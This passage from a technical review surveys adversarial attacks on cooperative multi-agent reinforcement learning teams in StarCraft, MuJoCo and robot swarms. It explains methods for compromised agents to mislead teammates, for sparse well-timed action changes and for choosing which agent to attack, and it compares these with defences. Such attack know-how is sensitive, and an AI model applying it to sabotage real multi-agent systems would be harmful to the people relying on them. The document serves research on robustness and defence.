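| Advances or retreats, equally often | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always walks in circles | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Walking in circles is the only behaviour here that breaks the teammate's policy, but an agent rewarded for mutual information gets no reward for it. The agent gets the most reward by advancing and retreating like a normal team member and drawing the normal response.

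The teammates' policies are frozen, so the attacker can't change how they react in a given situation. It can only look for situations where their reactions are already predictable, and these are mostly familiar from training. Majority influence therefore rewards the compromised agent for fitting in with the team, so Li and colleagues drop it and keep only the overall uncertainty.

The remaining quantity isn't strictly a measure of influence. A teammate that flips a coin whatever the others do has 1 bit of overall uncertainty, though nobody is influencing it. The quantity can still work as a reward, because the attacker earns more by steering the game into situations where its teammates no longer have a clear best action.

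### Choosing what the teammates should do wrong

The attacker can't look inside its teammates' policies, so it trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the true state and everyone's current actions. It averages the predictions over the actions that the compromised agent might take. Call the result $\bar{p}^{\,j}$, the expected behaviour of teammate $j$. If that teammate has $|U|$ possible actions, then

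$$H(\bar{p}^{\,j}) = \log |U| - D_{KL}(\bar{p}^{\,j} \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Maximising the uncertainty thus means pushing the teammate towards choosing its actions uniformly at random.

But a team can do worse than behave randomly. Two Marines that pick their targets at random will sometimes shoot at the same enemy, which they would never do if they deliberately picked different targets. Li and colleagues therefore replace the uniform distribution with specific target actions chosen by a second reinforcement learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle.

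At each step of training, the oracle sees the true state and everyone's current actions and proposes one action $v^j$ for each teammate to take next. It learns from the same reward as the attacker, so it should come to propose the combination of actions that does the most damage in the long run. The teammates never receive these proposals. They only affect the compromised agent's reward:

$$r^{AMI}_t = r^{adv}_t + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} d\big(\bar{p}^{\,j}_t,\, v^j_t\big).$$

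The term $r^{adv}$ rewards damage to the team. The sum rewards the compromised agent when its teammates are likely to do what the oracle proposed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sum. With $\lambda = 0$, AMI is the method of Gleave and colleagues applied to a team. In StarCraft, where agents choose from a list of actions, $d$ equals $-2\,(1 - \bar{p}^{\,j}(v^j))$. If the compromised agent raises the chance that a teammate takes the proposed action from 20% to 70%, $d$ rises from −1.6 to −0.6, which adds 0.1 to the reward at $\lambda = 0.1$.

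The compromised agent and the oracle train together. The oracle can propose riskier actions for a teammate that the compromised agent influences strongly, and small mistakes for one it influences weakly. After training, the attacker needs only the compromised agent's policy and discards the oracle and the prediction network.

Li and colleagues prove that the oracle's value estimates converge, but not that the oracle helps. In their equation, neither the attacker's reward $r^{adv}$ nor the next state depends on what the oracle proposes. As long as the compromised agent's policy stays fixed, every proposal has the same value, so the estimates give no basis for choosing among them. Proposals matter only because they change what the compromised agent learns later. The proof doesn't cover that effect, so evidence that the oracle helps has to come from experiments.

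### Twelve simulated tasks

Li and colleagues attacked MAPPO teams on six SMAC maps and in six tasks from multi-agent MuJoCo, a simulator in which several agents each control some of one robot's joints and try to make it run. The compromised agent was always the first on the team. They compared AMI with four other attacks: Gleave and colleagues' original method, two later refinements of it for two-player games, and an observation attack on teams, which they allowed to set the compromised agent's actions directly. Over five training runs per method, AMI did best in 10 of the 12 tasks.

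These results measure the attacker's reward. In StarCraft, the attacker gained reward for losses on its own team and lost reward for enemy losses, while in MuJoCo it gained more when the robot ran more slowly. A higher reward means an attack did more damage, but it doesn't show how many games the team lost. A later comparison of ways to choose the compromised agent did measure win rates under AMI. AMI's lead over the plain method may also be partly due to tuning, because Li and colleagues adjusted its extra setting, $\lambda$, for the best performance, and the plain method has no equivalent setting.

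They then tested the attack with parts removed or changed on one StarCraft map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and in one MuJoCo task, HalfCheetah 6x1, where six agents each control one joint. AMI became weaker when it included majority influence again, and also when it pushed teammates towards random actions instead of the oracle's targets. In HalfCheetah, the version with majority influence did worse than Gleave and colleagues' method, which has no influence reward. Ordinary mutual information also usually did worse than no influence reward, and giving it more weight made the attack weaker. This supports the argument that majority influence makes the attacker conform, since a reward that was merely useless would at most have been a distraction at low weights.

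AMI's influence reward worked best at a moderate weight. Of the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the best $\lambda$ was 0.1 in StarCraft and 1 in HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that larger values make training unstable and amplify prediction errors, so the attacker focuses too much on the next step. The choice of formula for the distance $d$ made little difference.

### Ten robots that try to gather

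Li and colleagues also tested the attack on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that start at random positions in an indoor arena and have to gather in one place. They trained both the team and the attacker in simulation and kept the policies fixed on the real robots. The attacker's reward was based on the distances between all the robots. Over ten runs of each attack, AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the next best attack's, a statistically significant difference.

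Li and colleagues photographed the robots' final positions after each attack. Under every attack except AMI, the compromised robot had moved away and the other nine had gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine joined the compromised robot instead of the group.

Most of the team still gathered, so this is far from the collapse on 2s3z, but drawing away even one robot matters under this reward. Ten robots form 45 pairs. If the compromised robot stays away alone, 9 pairs are apart. If it misleads one teammate into joining it, 7 more pairs are apart, for a total of 16, because each of the two is separated from the other eight.

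### How ten Marines fail against eleven

Li and colleagues describe one StarCraft game on the map 10m_vs_11m. At the start, the compromised Marine drew some of its teammates back, splitting the team into two groups. The enemy killed the Marines that arrived first and then concentrated its fire on the rest. At the end, the compromised Marine walked up to the enemy and died too, which presumably added to its reward.

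Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how much such a split weakens the team. Ten Marines that fight together have a strength of $10^2 = 100$, and without the compromised one the other nine have $9^2 = 81$. If the nine arrive as a group of five and then a group of four, their strength is only $5^2 + 4^2 = 41$. The group sizes are invented and the law ignores tactics, but in this example the split reduces the team's strength by 40, about twice the 19 lost with the compromised Marine.

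Under AMI, the teammates also stopped focusing their fire and shot at different enemies. Trained teams usually shoot at one enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. A wounded Marine does as much damage as a healthy one, so spreading the same shots over several enemies leaves more of them firing back.

The oracle's proposals fit both mistakes. Early in the game, it proposed that teammates 3 and 7 go north, which would make them arrive later than those heading straight east, and that teammate 9, which was already going east, turn back or stand still. During the fight, it proposed a different enemy for each of the three. Its proposals had settled on definite actions for teammates 3 and 9, which reacted more strongly to the compromised Marine, but were more random for teammate 7, which reacted less.

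### Misleading teammates and abandoning them

A compromised agent can harm its team by withdrawing its own contribution or by changing what the others do. In the contest between the blocker and the runner, Gleave and colleagues also tried blockers that moved at random or not at all, and these won less than 1% of their games. Withdrawing does more damage in a cooperative team because the others need the missing member. On 2s3z, a Stalker that acted at random was enough to make its team lose nearly every game.

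Li and colleagues compared AMI with four other attacks, none of which was simply a random or motionless agent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the experiments therefore can't separate the attacker's influence from the loss of an ally. They add that in their own tests, too, a team failed much more often when one member acted randomly.

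The objection is right about the total damage, but Li and colleagues have some evidence of influence on teammates. AMI and the plain method of Gleave and colleagues control the same agent, and either can train it to hide or stop shooting, so any extra damage from AMI probably comes from the teammates' behaviour. The robot experiment is more direct evidence, because the robot withdrawn by AMI attracted a second one, while those withdrawn by the other attacks did not.

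An attacker that learns only from the team's losses may never learn to mislead its teammates, because it can easily hurt the team by withdrawing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* when they tried to use adversaries to make cooperative agents more robust. Their adversaries had an incentive to sabotage the task, so the game stalled and the other agents stopped learning. To prevent this, they required each adversary's policy to be the best response to some possible partner. Researchers could restrict an attacker in the same way to measure how much damage a compromised agent can do while still playing plausibly.

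*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, from much of the same group as AMI, uses a StarCraft map where losing one unit's help should do less harm. Four Marines face three, so a team with one compromised Marine still has as many working units as the enemy. In one game, the compromised Marine walked down the map and two teammates followed it, leaving the last one alone against three enemies. In another, it advanced towards the enemy, and two teammates at half health fell back, apparently because an advancing ally normally means help is coming. This exposed a badly wounded Marine, which died at once.

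In both cases the teammates responded sensibly to a signal that had been reliable in training. The second team was misled even though it had trained with compromised members. If the compromised Marine had merely hidden, the others would have fought three against three in both games.

### Traitors added to a complete team

Another way to separate the two kinds of harm is to leave the team intact and add the attacker's agent to it. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained teams of six or eight Marines to fight armies of the same size, then added one, two or three "traitors" to each team. The traitors couldn't shoot their allies, but they could bump into them and move around in their view. In the six-Marine game, teams trained with QMIX, VDN and MAPPO all won nearly every time before a traitor joined.

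Traitors trained only on the negative of the team's reward tended to run away. This takes nothing away from a team that is otherwise intact, so they missed more harmful options. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for novel formations among the teammates. One network with fixed random weights turns the teammates' positions into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network predicts poorly for positions it has rarely seen, so the size of its error, $\Phi$, measures how unusual the formation is. They first trained this network on games with randomly moving traitors, so that ordinary jostling would earn little reward.

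At each step, the traitors receive the negative of the team's reward plus $\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, which is positive if the formation has become sufficiently more unusual. Over a whole game, with $\Phi$ set to zero at the end, these additions cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = -\Phi_0.$$

The traitors can't change the starting formation, so in theory the extra reward helps them explore without changing which policy is best for them. AMI's influence reward has no such guarantee. An attacker with a large $\lambda$ could do less damage to the team to gain more control over its teammates, which may be another reason AMI got weaker at high values of $\lambda$.

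Traitors trained with the novelty reward reduced the win rate more than traitors that stood still, moved at random or were trained without it. They collided with their allies at the start of the game and then moved back and forth at the edge of their allies' view. The advantage over training without the novelty reward was clearest with two or three traitors, so a single misleading agent seems to be a weaker threat. With two or three traitors, the smaller team also suffered more, as expected if the damage depends on the share of traitors.

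Peng and colleagues went further and used neutral units, which belong to neither army and can't attack anyone. The trained teams had already met neutral units that moved at random. The attacker then trained some of these units to make the team fail, without access to the team's reward or policies. The table gives the team's win rates:

| StarCraft map | No attack | With adversarial neutral units |
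|---|---|---|
| One Marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| 8m | 95% | 8% |
| MMM (ten units against ten) | 96% | 0% |

On 8m and MMM, the team lost almost every game even though all its members were present and under their own control. In a driving simulator, similar attacks by three adversarial cars reduced the success rate of three trained cars from 100% to 12%.

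A lone Marine has no teammates, yet its win rate still fell to 4%, so the attack doesn't depend on breaking cooperation. StarCraft units also can't walk through one another, so some of the damage may come from neutral units and traitors blocking paths rather than from misleading observations. Hiding the attacker's units from the team, as Gleave and colleagues did with the blocker, would help separate these explanations.

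### Training a team to expect a traitor

The obvious defence is to train the team against the attack. When Peng and colleagues did this on one map, the team's win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without one.

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* avoids this trade-off by letting agents behave differently depending on whom they trust. Each agent has an extra network that estimates which of the others are compromised from the agent's own history of observations and actions, and the agent's policy uses these estimates. During training, an attacker controls one randomly chosen agent and learns alongside the team at a faster rate, so the team always faces an attacker that has adapted to it.

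With four Marines against three, teams trained this way earned close to the maximum reward of 20 while a newly trained attacker controlled one of their members. When nobody was compromised, they did about as well as ordinary MAPPO teams. Telling the agents which teammate was compromised did not clearly improve their results, so they must have been able to recognise it well enough from its behaviour. Under attack, healthy Marines moved forward to shield wounded ones, and the team concentrated its fire. Since three Marines can evidently beat three while a fourth works against them, the ordinary teams' failures on this map came mostly from how the remaining members fought.

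The defence still assumes that only one agent is compromised and that it stays the same one for the whole game. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) allows a fixed group of compromised agents, which see the whole team's planned actions before choosing their own, while AMI's compromised agent acts at the same time as its teammates and can influence only their later actions. The paper's learning method looks for a joint policy that withstands the attack, without trying to find out which agents are compromised or what they actually did. However, it relies on a central controller that plans for every agent, which teams in StarCraft don't have during a game.

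## Attacks limited to a few moments of the game

The attacks on StarCraft teams described so far ran for the whole game. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how few steps an attacker needs to target to make a team fail. They argue that occasional failure or sabotage is a more realistic threat than the constant kind, because a machine that fails all the time is soon replaced and teammates soon catch a spy who sabotages everything. In one experiment, three Marines that normally won 97.2% of their games lost every game when the attacker changed about four of one Marine's actions per game.

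### A penalty for each changed action

This is an action attack, but the compromised agent follows its own policy whenever the attacker doesn't intervene. Write $K$ for the set of compromised agents, $u^i_t$ for the action that agent $i$ takes at step $t$, and $u^{i*}_t$ for the one its trained policy would have picked. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\{u^i_t\}_{i \in K}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in K} \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[u^i_t \neq u^{i*}_t\big] \leq N,$$

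while the teammates keep playing their trained actions. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the attacker has changed the action and 0 if not, so $N$ is the number of changed actions allowed per game. Changing two agents' actions at the same step counts twice.

Hu and Zhang didn't know in advance which $N$ would be interesting, so they replaced the limit with a penalty $\lambda$ for each changed action:

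$$\min_{\{u^i_t\}_{i \in K}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, \mathbf{u}_t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in K} \sum_t \mathbf{1}\big[u^i_t \neq u^{i*}_t\big]\Big].$$

An extra change is now worth making only if it lowers the team's expected reward by more than $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ generally leads to fewer changes, but it doesn't cap the number in any single game. The step counts Hu and Zhang report are therefore averages.

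Because the teammates are frozen, this is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the attacker receives $-r_t$ minus $\lambda$ for each action it changed. In every training game, the procedure uses the team's trained Q-values to find each agent's normal action. The teammates take their normal actions, while a compromised agent takes the action picked by a new network, $Q^{adv}$, or occasionally a random one to explore. There is no penalty if that action matches the normal one. The algorithm stores the results in a memory of past games and repeatedly samples from it to improve $Q^{adv}$.

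In effect, the new network controls the agent at every step and learns to copy the normal policy most of the time. Hu and Zhang train it with QMIX even when only one agent is compromised. A single agent has no other Q-values to combine with its own, but the mixing network lets the attacker use the true state during training. During the attack, $Q^{adv}$ needs only the compromised agent's observations.

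### Why the agent's certainty is a poor guide

Researchers had already studied when to attack a single agent, often with simple rules. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes one method that strikes only when the agent's estimated future reward is above a threshold. Another, the strategically-timed attack, strikes when the agent most strongly prefers one action to the others. For an agent with Q-values, Hu and Zhang measure this preference as

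$$\delta_t = \max_u \text{softmax}(Q)(u) - \min_u \text{softmax}(Q)(u),$$

where the softmax function turns the Q-values into probabilities. The idea seems reasonable, since an agent that strongly prefers one action probably has something to lose by taking another.

Hu and Zhang use an invented game to show that the rule can miss the best moment to attack. The player has two actions at each step, every sequence of actions leads to its own ending, and only the ending gives a reward. Perfect play earns 50. The attacker may change two actions.

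| Where the attacker forces the other action | Q-value of the best action | Q-value of the other action | $\delta$ | Lowest possible final reward after one more attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 50 | 48 | 0.76 | 0 or more |
| Point B, later than A | 50 | 49 | 0.46 | −100 |
| Any other step of perfect play | 50 | 47 or less | 0.9 or more | 0 or more |

After the wrong action at B, the player can still earn 49, but only by choosing correctly at C, the last step. The wrong action at C gives −100. An attacker with two changes should therefore skip A and attack at B and C.

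B has the smallest gap of any step on the path of perfect play, so the rule ranks it last. Lowering the threshold until it includes B doesn't help, because the attacker would then strike at A first, and the game would never reach B. The rule would easily select C, where the gap is 149, but the game reaches C only through B.

These Q-values assume the best possible play from the next step on, as QMIX's team value does in the attack on the Stalker, so they give almost no information about the damage a second strike could do.

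In a second example with three actions, the Q-values at the decisive point are 50, 49 and 48, and the action with a Q-value of 49 leads to the −100. An attacker that always forces the action with the lowest Q-value would miss the −100, however good its timing. The attacker therefore has to learn both when to attack and which action to force.

These games show only that the rules can fail. In StarCraft, the worst outcomes don't necessarily occur where the gaps are smallest.

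### How much depends on timing

Hu and Zhang attacked QMIX teams on eight SMAC maps and measured each win rate over 1,000 games. They trained each learned attack five times with different random seeds, discarded the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and reported the other three. This makes the results look steadier than they were. It may also understate what the method can do, because it discards the strongest attack, which a real attacker would keep. They chose which values of $\lambda$ to report partly by whether those values lowered the win rate substantially.

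The table compares team win rates under their method and under simpler attacks on one unit. The random attacks struck at 10% to 25% of steps, depending on the map. On the map so_many_baneling, seven Zealots face 32 Banelings, small units that blow themselves up.

| Attack | 3m, a Marine | 8m, a Marine | 2s3z, a Stalker | 1c3s5z, the Colossus | so_many_baneling, a Zealot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
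| None | 97.2% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Random moments, random actions | 85.3% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Random moments, lowest-Q action | 48.6% | 33.7% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| Moments of greatest certainty, lowest-Q action | 26.7% | 24.1% | 50.8% | 45.7% | 78.0% |
| Learned moments, lowest-Q action | 0.0% | 0.6% | 22.1% | 2.5% | 53.6% |
| Learned moments and actions | 0.0% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.4–0.5% | 0.0–0.1% | 6.6–8.4% |

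The certainty rule beat random timing on every map tested, but it changed more actions than the full method and still left the teams with far more wins. On 3m, it changed nearly 16 actions to cut the win rate to 26.7%, while the full method changed about four to cut it to zero.

Learning which action to force mattered less consistently. On 3m and 8m, an attacker that learned only when to attack and always forced the lowest-Q action did about as well as the full method. It did much worse on 2s3z and so_many_baneling. The trap in the second example may be closer to what happens on those maps.

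Random interference at a few moments did little on several of these maps. On 2s3z, a Stalker acting randomly in 10% of steps lowered the win rate by less than half a percentage point, whereas Lin and colleagues had found that a Stalker acting randomly for a whole game cut it to 3.4%. Planning added little when the attacker controlled that Stalker permanently, but an attacker with only a few interventions depends on planning for nearly all of its effect.

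This weakens one of Hu and Zhang's two motivations. Real machines do fail occasionally, but rarely at the worst moment, so the random attacks model these failures better. Their other motivation, the comparison to a spy, is more convincing.

SMAC agents act about three times per second of game time, so the Marine on 3m misbehaves for only four steps, or roughly a second and a half in total. A Marine could fire two or three shots in that time, and the team needs about 24 to kill all three enemies. The missing shots alone can hardly explain the drop from 97.2% to zero. The later effects of each changed action are a more likely cause. For example, the Marine might step out of range at the start of the fight, leaving its two teammates to take all the enemy fire until it returns.

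The attack on the Stalker in 2s3z shows such after-effects more clearly. The attacked games lasted 119.5 steps on average, and the map's time limit is 120, so nearly all of them must have run out of time with at least one unit alive on each side. The Stalker probably stayed away from the enemy, as it often did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. But here the attacker changed only about 11 of its actions. The Stalker's own policy chose the other 108 or so and still didn't finish the fight.

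Long games also make the share of attacked steps misleading. Eleven changed actions in 119.5 steps is 9%, but in 45 steps, which is closer to the length of a real fight on this map, it would be about a quarter. The number of changed actions is therefore safer to compare. Hu and Zhang mention attacks on 3 of 40 steps in their abstract. Their closest result for a single unit is an attack on the Colossus on 1c3s5z in about 3.5 of 46 steps, which left a win rate of 0.3%.

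### Important units and larger teams

Which unit the attacker compromises can matter more than how often it attacks. On 1c3s5z, changing four of the Colossus's actions in a game of about 44 steps was enough to make the team lose. When the attacker instead changed about 50 of a Stalker's actions, which covered most of the game, the team still won over 80% of the time on average. The team, its policies and the enemy were the same in both cases. A Colossus is much sturdier than the other units and damages several enemies at once, so the team's tactics presumably rely on it.

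The next table gives results for the less vulnerable teams. It uses Hu and Zhang's full method, with the smaller penalty where they report two. The range in each cell covers the three training runs.

| Map | Compromised units | Clean win rate | Win rate under attack | Changed actions per game | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | One Stalker | 99.5% | 80–86% | 46–52 | 60–68 |
| 1c3s5z | One Zealot | 99.5% | 77–80% | 42–45 | 56–61 |
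| 1c3s5z | One Stalker and one Zealot | 99.5% | 25–30% | 48–59 each | 79 |
| 3s_vs_4z | One of three Stalkers | 90.8% | 46–49% | 20–24 | 163–175 |
| 25m | One of 25 Marines | 98.4% | 66–74% | 45–52 | 57–63 |
| 25m | Three of 25 Marines | 98.5% | 44–45% | 3–5 each | 50–52 |
| 25m | Five of 25 Marines | 98.4% | 16–19% | 3.5–4.1 each | 56–59 |

On 1c3s5z, attacking only the Stalker lowers the team's performance by about 16 percentage points on average, and attacking only the Zealot lowers it by about 21. Attacking both lowers it by about 72, nearly twice the sum. A team with some strength to spare can absorb one failing unit, but it then has no reserve left for a second. For observation attacks on teams with safety rules, Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the added safety violations that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but only in proportion to the perturbation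 budget. An upper limit can't prove that real damage grows this fast, but the 1c3s5z results show that damage can grow faster than the number of attacked units.

The team of 25 Marines still won roughly 66% to 74% of its games when a learned attacker changed most of one Marine's actions. It won 71.8% when that Marine was forced to take its lowest-Q action at every step, so the learned attacker did little or no better. The attacker seems to have reached the limit of the damage one Marine in 25 can do, whether by shooting badly or by misleading the others.

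Spreading the attack over more units worked far better. With five compromised Marines, the attacker brought the win rate below 20% by changing about 19 actions in total, out of nearly 1,500 that the team's 25 units could take in a game of that length. The strongest single-unit attacks on this map changed more than twice as many actions. When the same five Marines took random actions at the same rate, the team still won 96.5% of its games.

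On 8m, attacking two Marines took only about 3.1 changes per game in total to cut the win rate from 87.9% to around 21%. Attacking one Marine took five to seven changes, but the team then lost almost every game. Attacking a single unit was therefore enough against the team of eight on 8m, but not against the team of 25 on 25m.

Team size doesn't explain everything, though. On 3s_vs_4z, the attacker compromised a third of the team, and the team still won nearly half of its games. With a larger penalty, which reduced the number of changes to between 9 and 16, the team won 56% to 60%. Stalkers can shoot from a distance and Zealots can't, so the usual way to win is to shoot, step back and repeat, for more than 160 steps. Perhaps a Stalker has time to recover from an early mistake in such a long game, or perhaps each Stalker depends less on the other two's actions. Hu and Zhang's figures don't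 distinguish between these explanations.

They repeated some of the attacks on teams trained with VDN and with QTRAN, another algorithm that learns a team value from individual Q-values but with looser restrictions than QMIX. With the Colossus compromised, about five changes left VDN teams winning around 4% of their games, and about four left QTRAN teams winning none. VDN also did worse than QMIX on 25m once several Marines were compromised:

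| Compromised Marines on 25m | QMIX | VDN |
|---|---|---|
| One | 66–74% | 70–76% |
| Three | 44–45% | 11–14% |
| Five | 16–19% | 1% |

In the lower two rows, the attacker changed about three to five actions per Marine. The VDN teams still won over 95% of their games when these Marines acted randomly at 10% of steps, so they weren't already weak. QMIX is therefore not the only method vulnerable to well-timed attacks. QTRAN played 25m too poorly for an attack on it to show much.

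### Later attacks with a limited number of steps

Hu and Zhang fixed the compromised agents in advance and left the choice of agent to future work. Some later attacks, including *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, pick a new agent during the game. This gives the attacker more freedom, so it might need fewer steps.

The results of Lee and colleagues don't support this. Their attack targets one unit and then the units that come to help it, for a fixed number of steps per game. On 8m, attacking four steps cut a QMIX team's win rate to 11.4%, but the attacker could change up to ten actions because it targeted three helpers in three of those steps. On 1c3s5z, the team still won 59.2% of games after eight attacked steps, while Hu and Zhang needed only about four changes to the Colossus's actions to bring the win rate to zero. Lee and colleagues also tested attackers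 that target a single unit at a time for the same number of steps. Against these, win rates were 71.2% on 8m and 83.0% on 1c3s5z.

The comparison is a little unfair to the later work. Lee and colleagues designed their attack to help train more robust teams, so it starts from a randomly chosen unit, which on 1c3s5z is the Colossus only one time in nine. They also trained their attackers separately from the teams attacked in the tests. Hu and Zhang's attacker trained against the exact team it would later attack, always through the same unit. That preparation probably saves more steps than the freedom to switch units does.

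In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied when an attacker should alter the messages one agent receives from its teammates. They write that no published work had considered when to attack a team trained by reinforcement learning, but Hu and Zhang had done so. They compared several timing rules at attack rates of about 25%, 50% and 75% of steps, all higher than the roughly 18% that was enough on 3m. However, they weren't looking for the smallest number of attacked steps that would suffice, and altering a message often doesn't change what the agent does.

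Standen and colleagues' experiments still give good evidence that the timing of changes matters more than their number. In one task, up to 20 cars have to cross a network of four junctions without colliding, and each car can only go or stop. When the cars shared their full observations, there were 0.14 collisions per game without an attack. One rule chose cars and moments by the ratio between the highest and lowest Q-values. It changed the car's action at every attacked step, but at the 75% rate there were only 0.17 collisions per game. Their own method picks moments when a small change to the messages would shift the agent's choice towards actions it rates as bad. At the 25% rate, it caused 13.55 collisions per game.

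The certainty rule that Hu and Zhang criticise did fairly well on the same task. Standen and colleagues' version, based on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, caused about 8 collisions at the 25% rate and 22 at the 75% rate, the highest figure for any method. An attacker that intervenes that often no longer has to be selective.

Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task where three agents must reach the same place, most of the timing rules raised the team's reward at the 25% rate, in several cases from 1.56 to about 2. Standen and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since a forced action can't improve on an optimal policy. Hu and Zhang's tables show a similar result on bane_vs_bane, a battle between two armies of 24 small units. The team won 84.0% of its games without an attack and 90% to 92% when several of its units took random or lowest-Q actions at random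 moments, a difference too large to be luck over 1,000 games. Hu and Zhang's learned attack on three of the same units lowered the win rate to between 27% and 45%, but it needed to change more than 100 actions per game.

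## Choosing which agent to attack

Lin and colleagues always altered the observations of the same Stalker, and AMI always controlled the first agent on the team. Neither attack has a way to check whether another unit would be a better target. The choice of target can determine the result, as it did when Hu and Zhang attacked the Colossus instead of a Stalker on 1c3s5z.

In a small team, an attacker could train one attack per agent and keep the best, which takes nine training runs on 1c3s5z. Attacking several agents at once requires many more runs, because nine units form 36 pairs and 84 trios. This method also doesn't determine whether the attacker should switch targets during the game. A Marine may matter a great deal at the front of the fight but hardly at all once it has fallen back.

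### Searching for critical agents at every step

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed an attack called RTCA that picks its targets anew at every step. It is a white-box observation attack. They call an agent critical if its actions affect the team more than anyone else's at that moment. RTCA looks for a set $M$ of agents, and a harmful action for each of them, that together give the lowest team value:

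$$\min_{M,\ \mathbf{u}^M} \tilde{Q}(s, \mathbf{u}^M, \mathbf{u}^{-M}).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}^M$ are the actions the attacker wants the agents in $M$ to take, and $\mathbf{u}^{-M}$ are the normal actions of the other agents. The attacker fixes the number of agents in $M$ beforehand, at one or two in the experiments.

RTCA solves this with differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate answers and improves them by combining them. Each candidate lists the agents' numbers and an action for each. The search starts with 400 random candidates and builds new ones from three existing ones:

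$$D_{new} = D_1 + 0.5\,(D_2 - D_3).$$

Suppose $D_1$ is agent 3 with action 6, $D_2$ is agent 5 with action 4, and $D_3$ is agent 1 with action 2. The new candidate is agent $3 + 0.5 \times (5 - 1) = 5$ with action $6 + 0.5 \times (4 - 2) = 7$. RTCA mixes it with an older candidate and keeps whichever of the two gives the lower team value. This requires only the value of each candidate, not gradients.

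That is more complex than necessary for a single compromised agent. A Marine on 8m has at most 13 actions while it is alive, so there are only 104 combinations of agent and action, and the attacker could check them all. With two compromised agents, there are 4,732. Agent numbers are also only labels, so arithmetic on them probably guides the choice of agent no better than random guessing.

The result depends more on $\tilde{Q}$, the estimate of the team value. Zhou and Liu don't use the one from the team's own training, because it assumes that every agent plays its best. They let the frozen team play, with occasional random actions, and train a new network with an algorithm called Sarsa:

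$$\tilde{Q}(s, \mathbf{u}) \approx r + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{u}'),$$

where $\mathbf{u}'$ is the joint action that the team actually takes next. The new network made a large difference against a VDN team on 2s3z. With VDN's own sum of Q-values as the guide, the attack left a win rate of 87%, and with the new network it left 52%. QMIX's own mixing network was a better guide than VDN's sum, and on 8m it even beat the new one.

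Sarsa solves only part of the problem because its estimate still assumes that the team returns to nearly normal play at the next step. RTCA therefore chooses the worst action for each step separately and can't plan sabotage over several steps.

Finally, RTCA uses the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, to push the chosen agents towards the chosen actions. The table gives win rates for QMIX teams over 32 games. In the "random agent" columns, the attacker picks random targets at every step and pushes them towards any action other than their normal one.

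| Map | No attack | One random agent | One agent, RTCA | Two random agents | Two agents, RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97% | 90% | 84% | 42% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 97% | 65% | 52% | 13% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 65% | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 90% | 61% | 35% | 6% | 6% |

Each game changes the win rate by about three percentage points, so RTCA and random targeting differ by only two games when they attack one agent on 8m. All eight Marines do the same job on that map, and a random choice often hits an important one. RTCA's search for targets helps more on 3s5z, where the units differ. With one agent attacked per step, RTCA cut a VDN team's win rate on 3s5z to 6%, compared with 42% for random targeting.

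These two attacks differ in both the agent they target and the action they push it towards, so comparing them doesn't show which choice helped. Zhou and Liu also tested an attack that learns harmful actions but targets a random agent. With one agent attacked on 3s5z, the team still won 65% of games. The attack was no more effective than pushing the agent towards any wrong action, which suggests that the choice of agent matters. But this attack was trained as if it could alter every unit's observations at once, so the actions it chose for a single unit may have been poor.

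RTCA's 52% on 2s3z is also far from the 0% that Lin and colleagues reached with one Stalker. RTCA was free to attack a Stalker at every step, so the gap probably comes from its short-sighted planning and its weaker control over what the agent does, not from its choice of targets. It alters each observation only once and within a small budget, and if this often fails to change the agent's action, being able to pick any agent helps little.

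The value network was useful against teams it had not been trained on. On 8m, a VDN team won 29% of its games when a network trained on a QMIX team's games guided the attack, and 68% when the network was trained on the VDN team's own games. Which mistakes are harmful seems to depend largely on the game and less on the particular team.

Zhou, Liu and two other researchers extended the method to continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, in *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space* (2024). Continuous actions can't be listed and searched, so the new attack, AMCA, adds gradient information to differential evolution and Sarsa. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits AMCA with moving from fixed to changing targets, but RTCA did so a year earlier.

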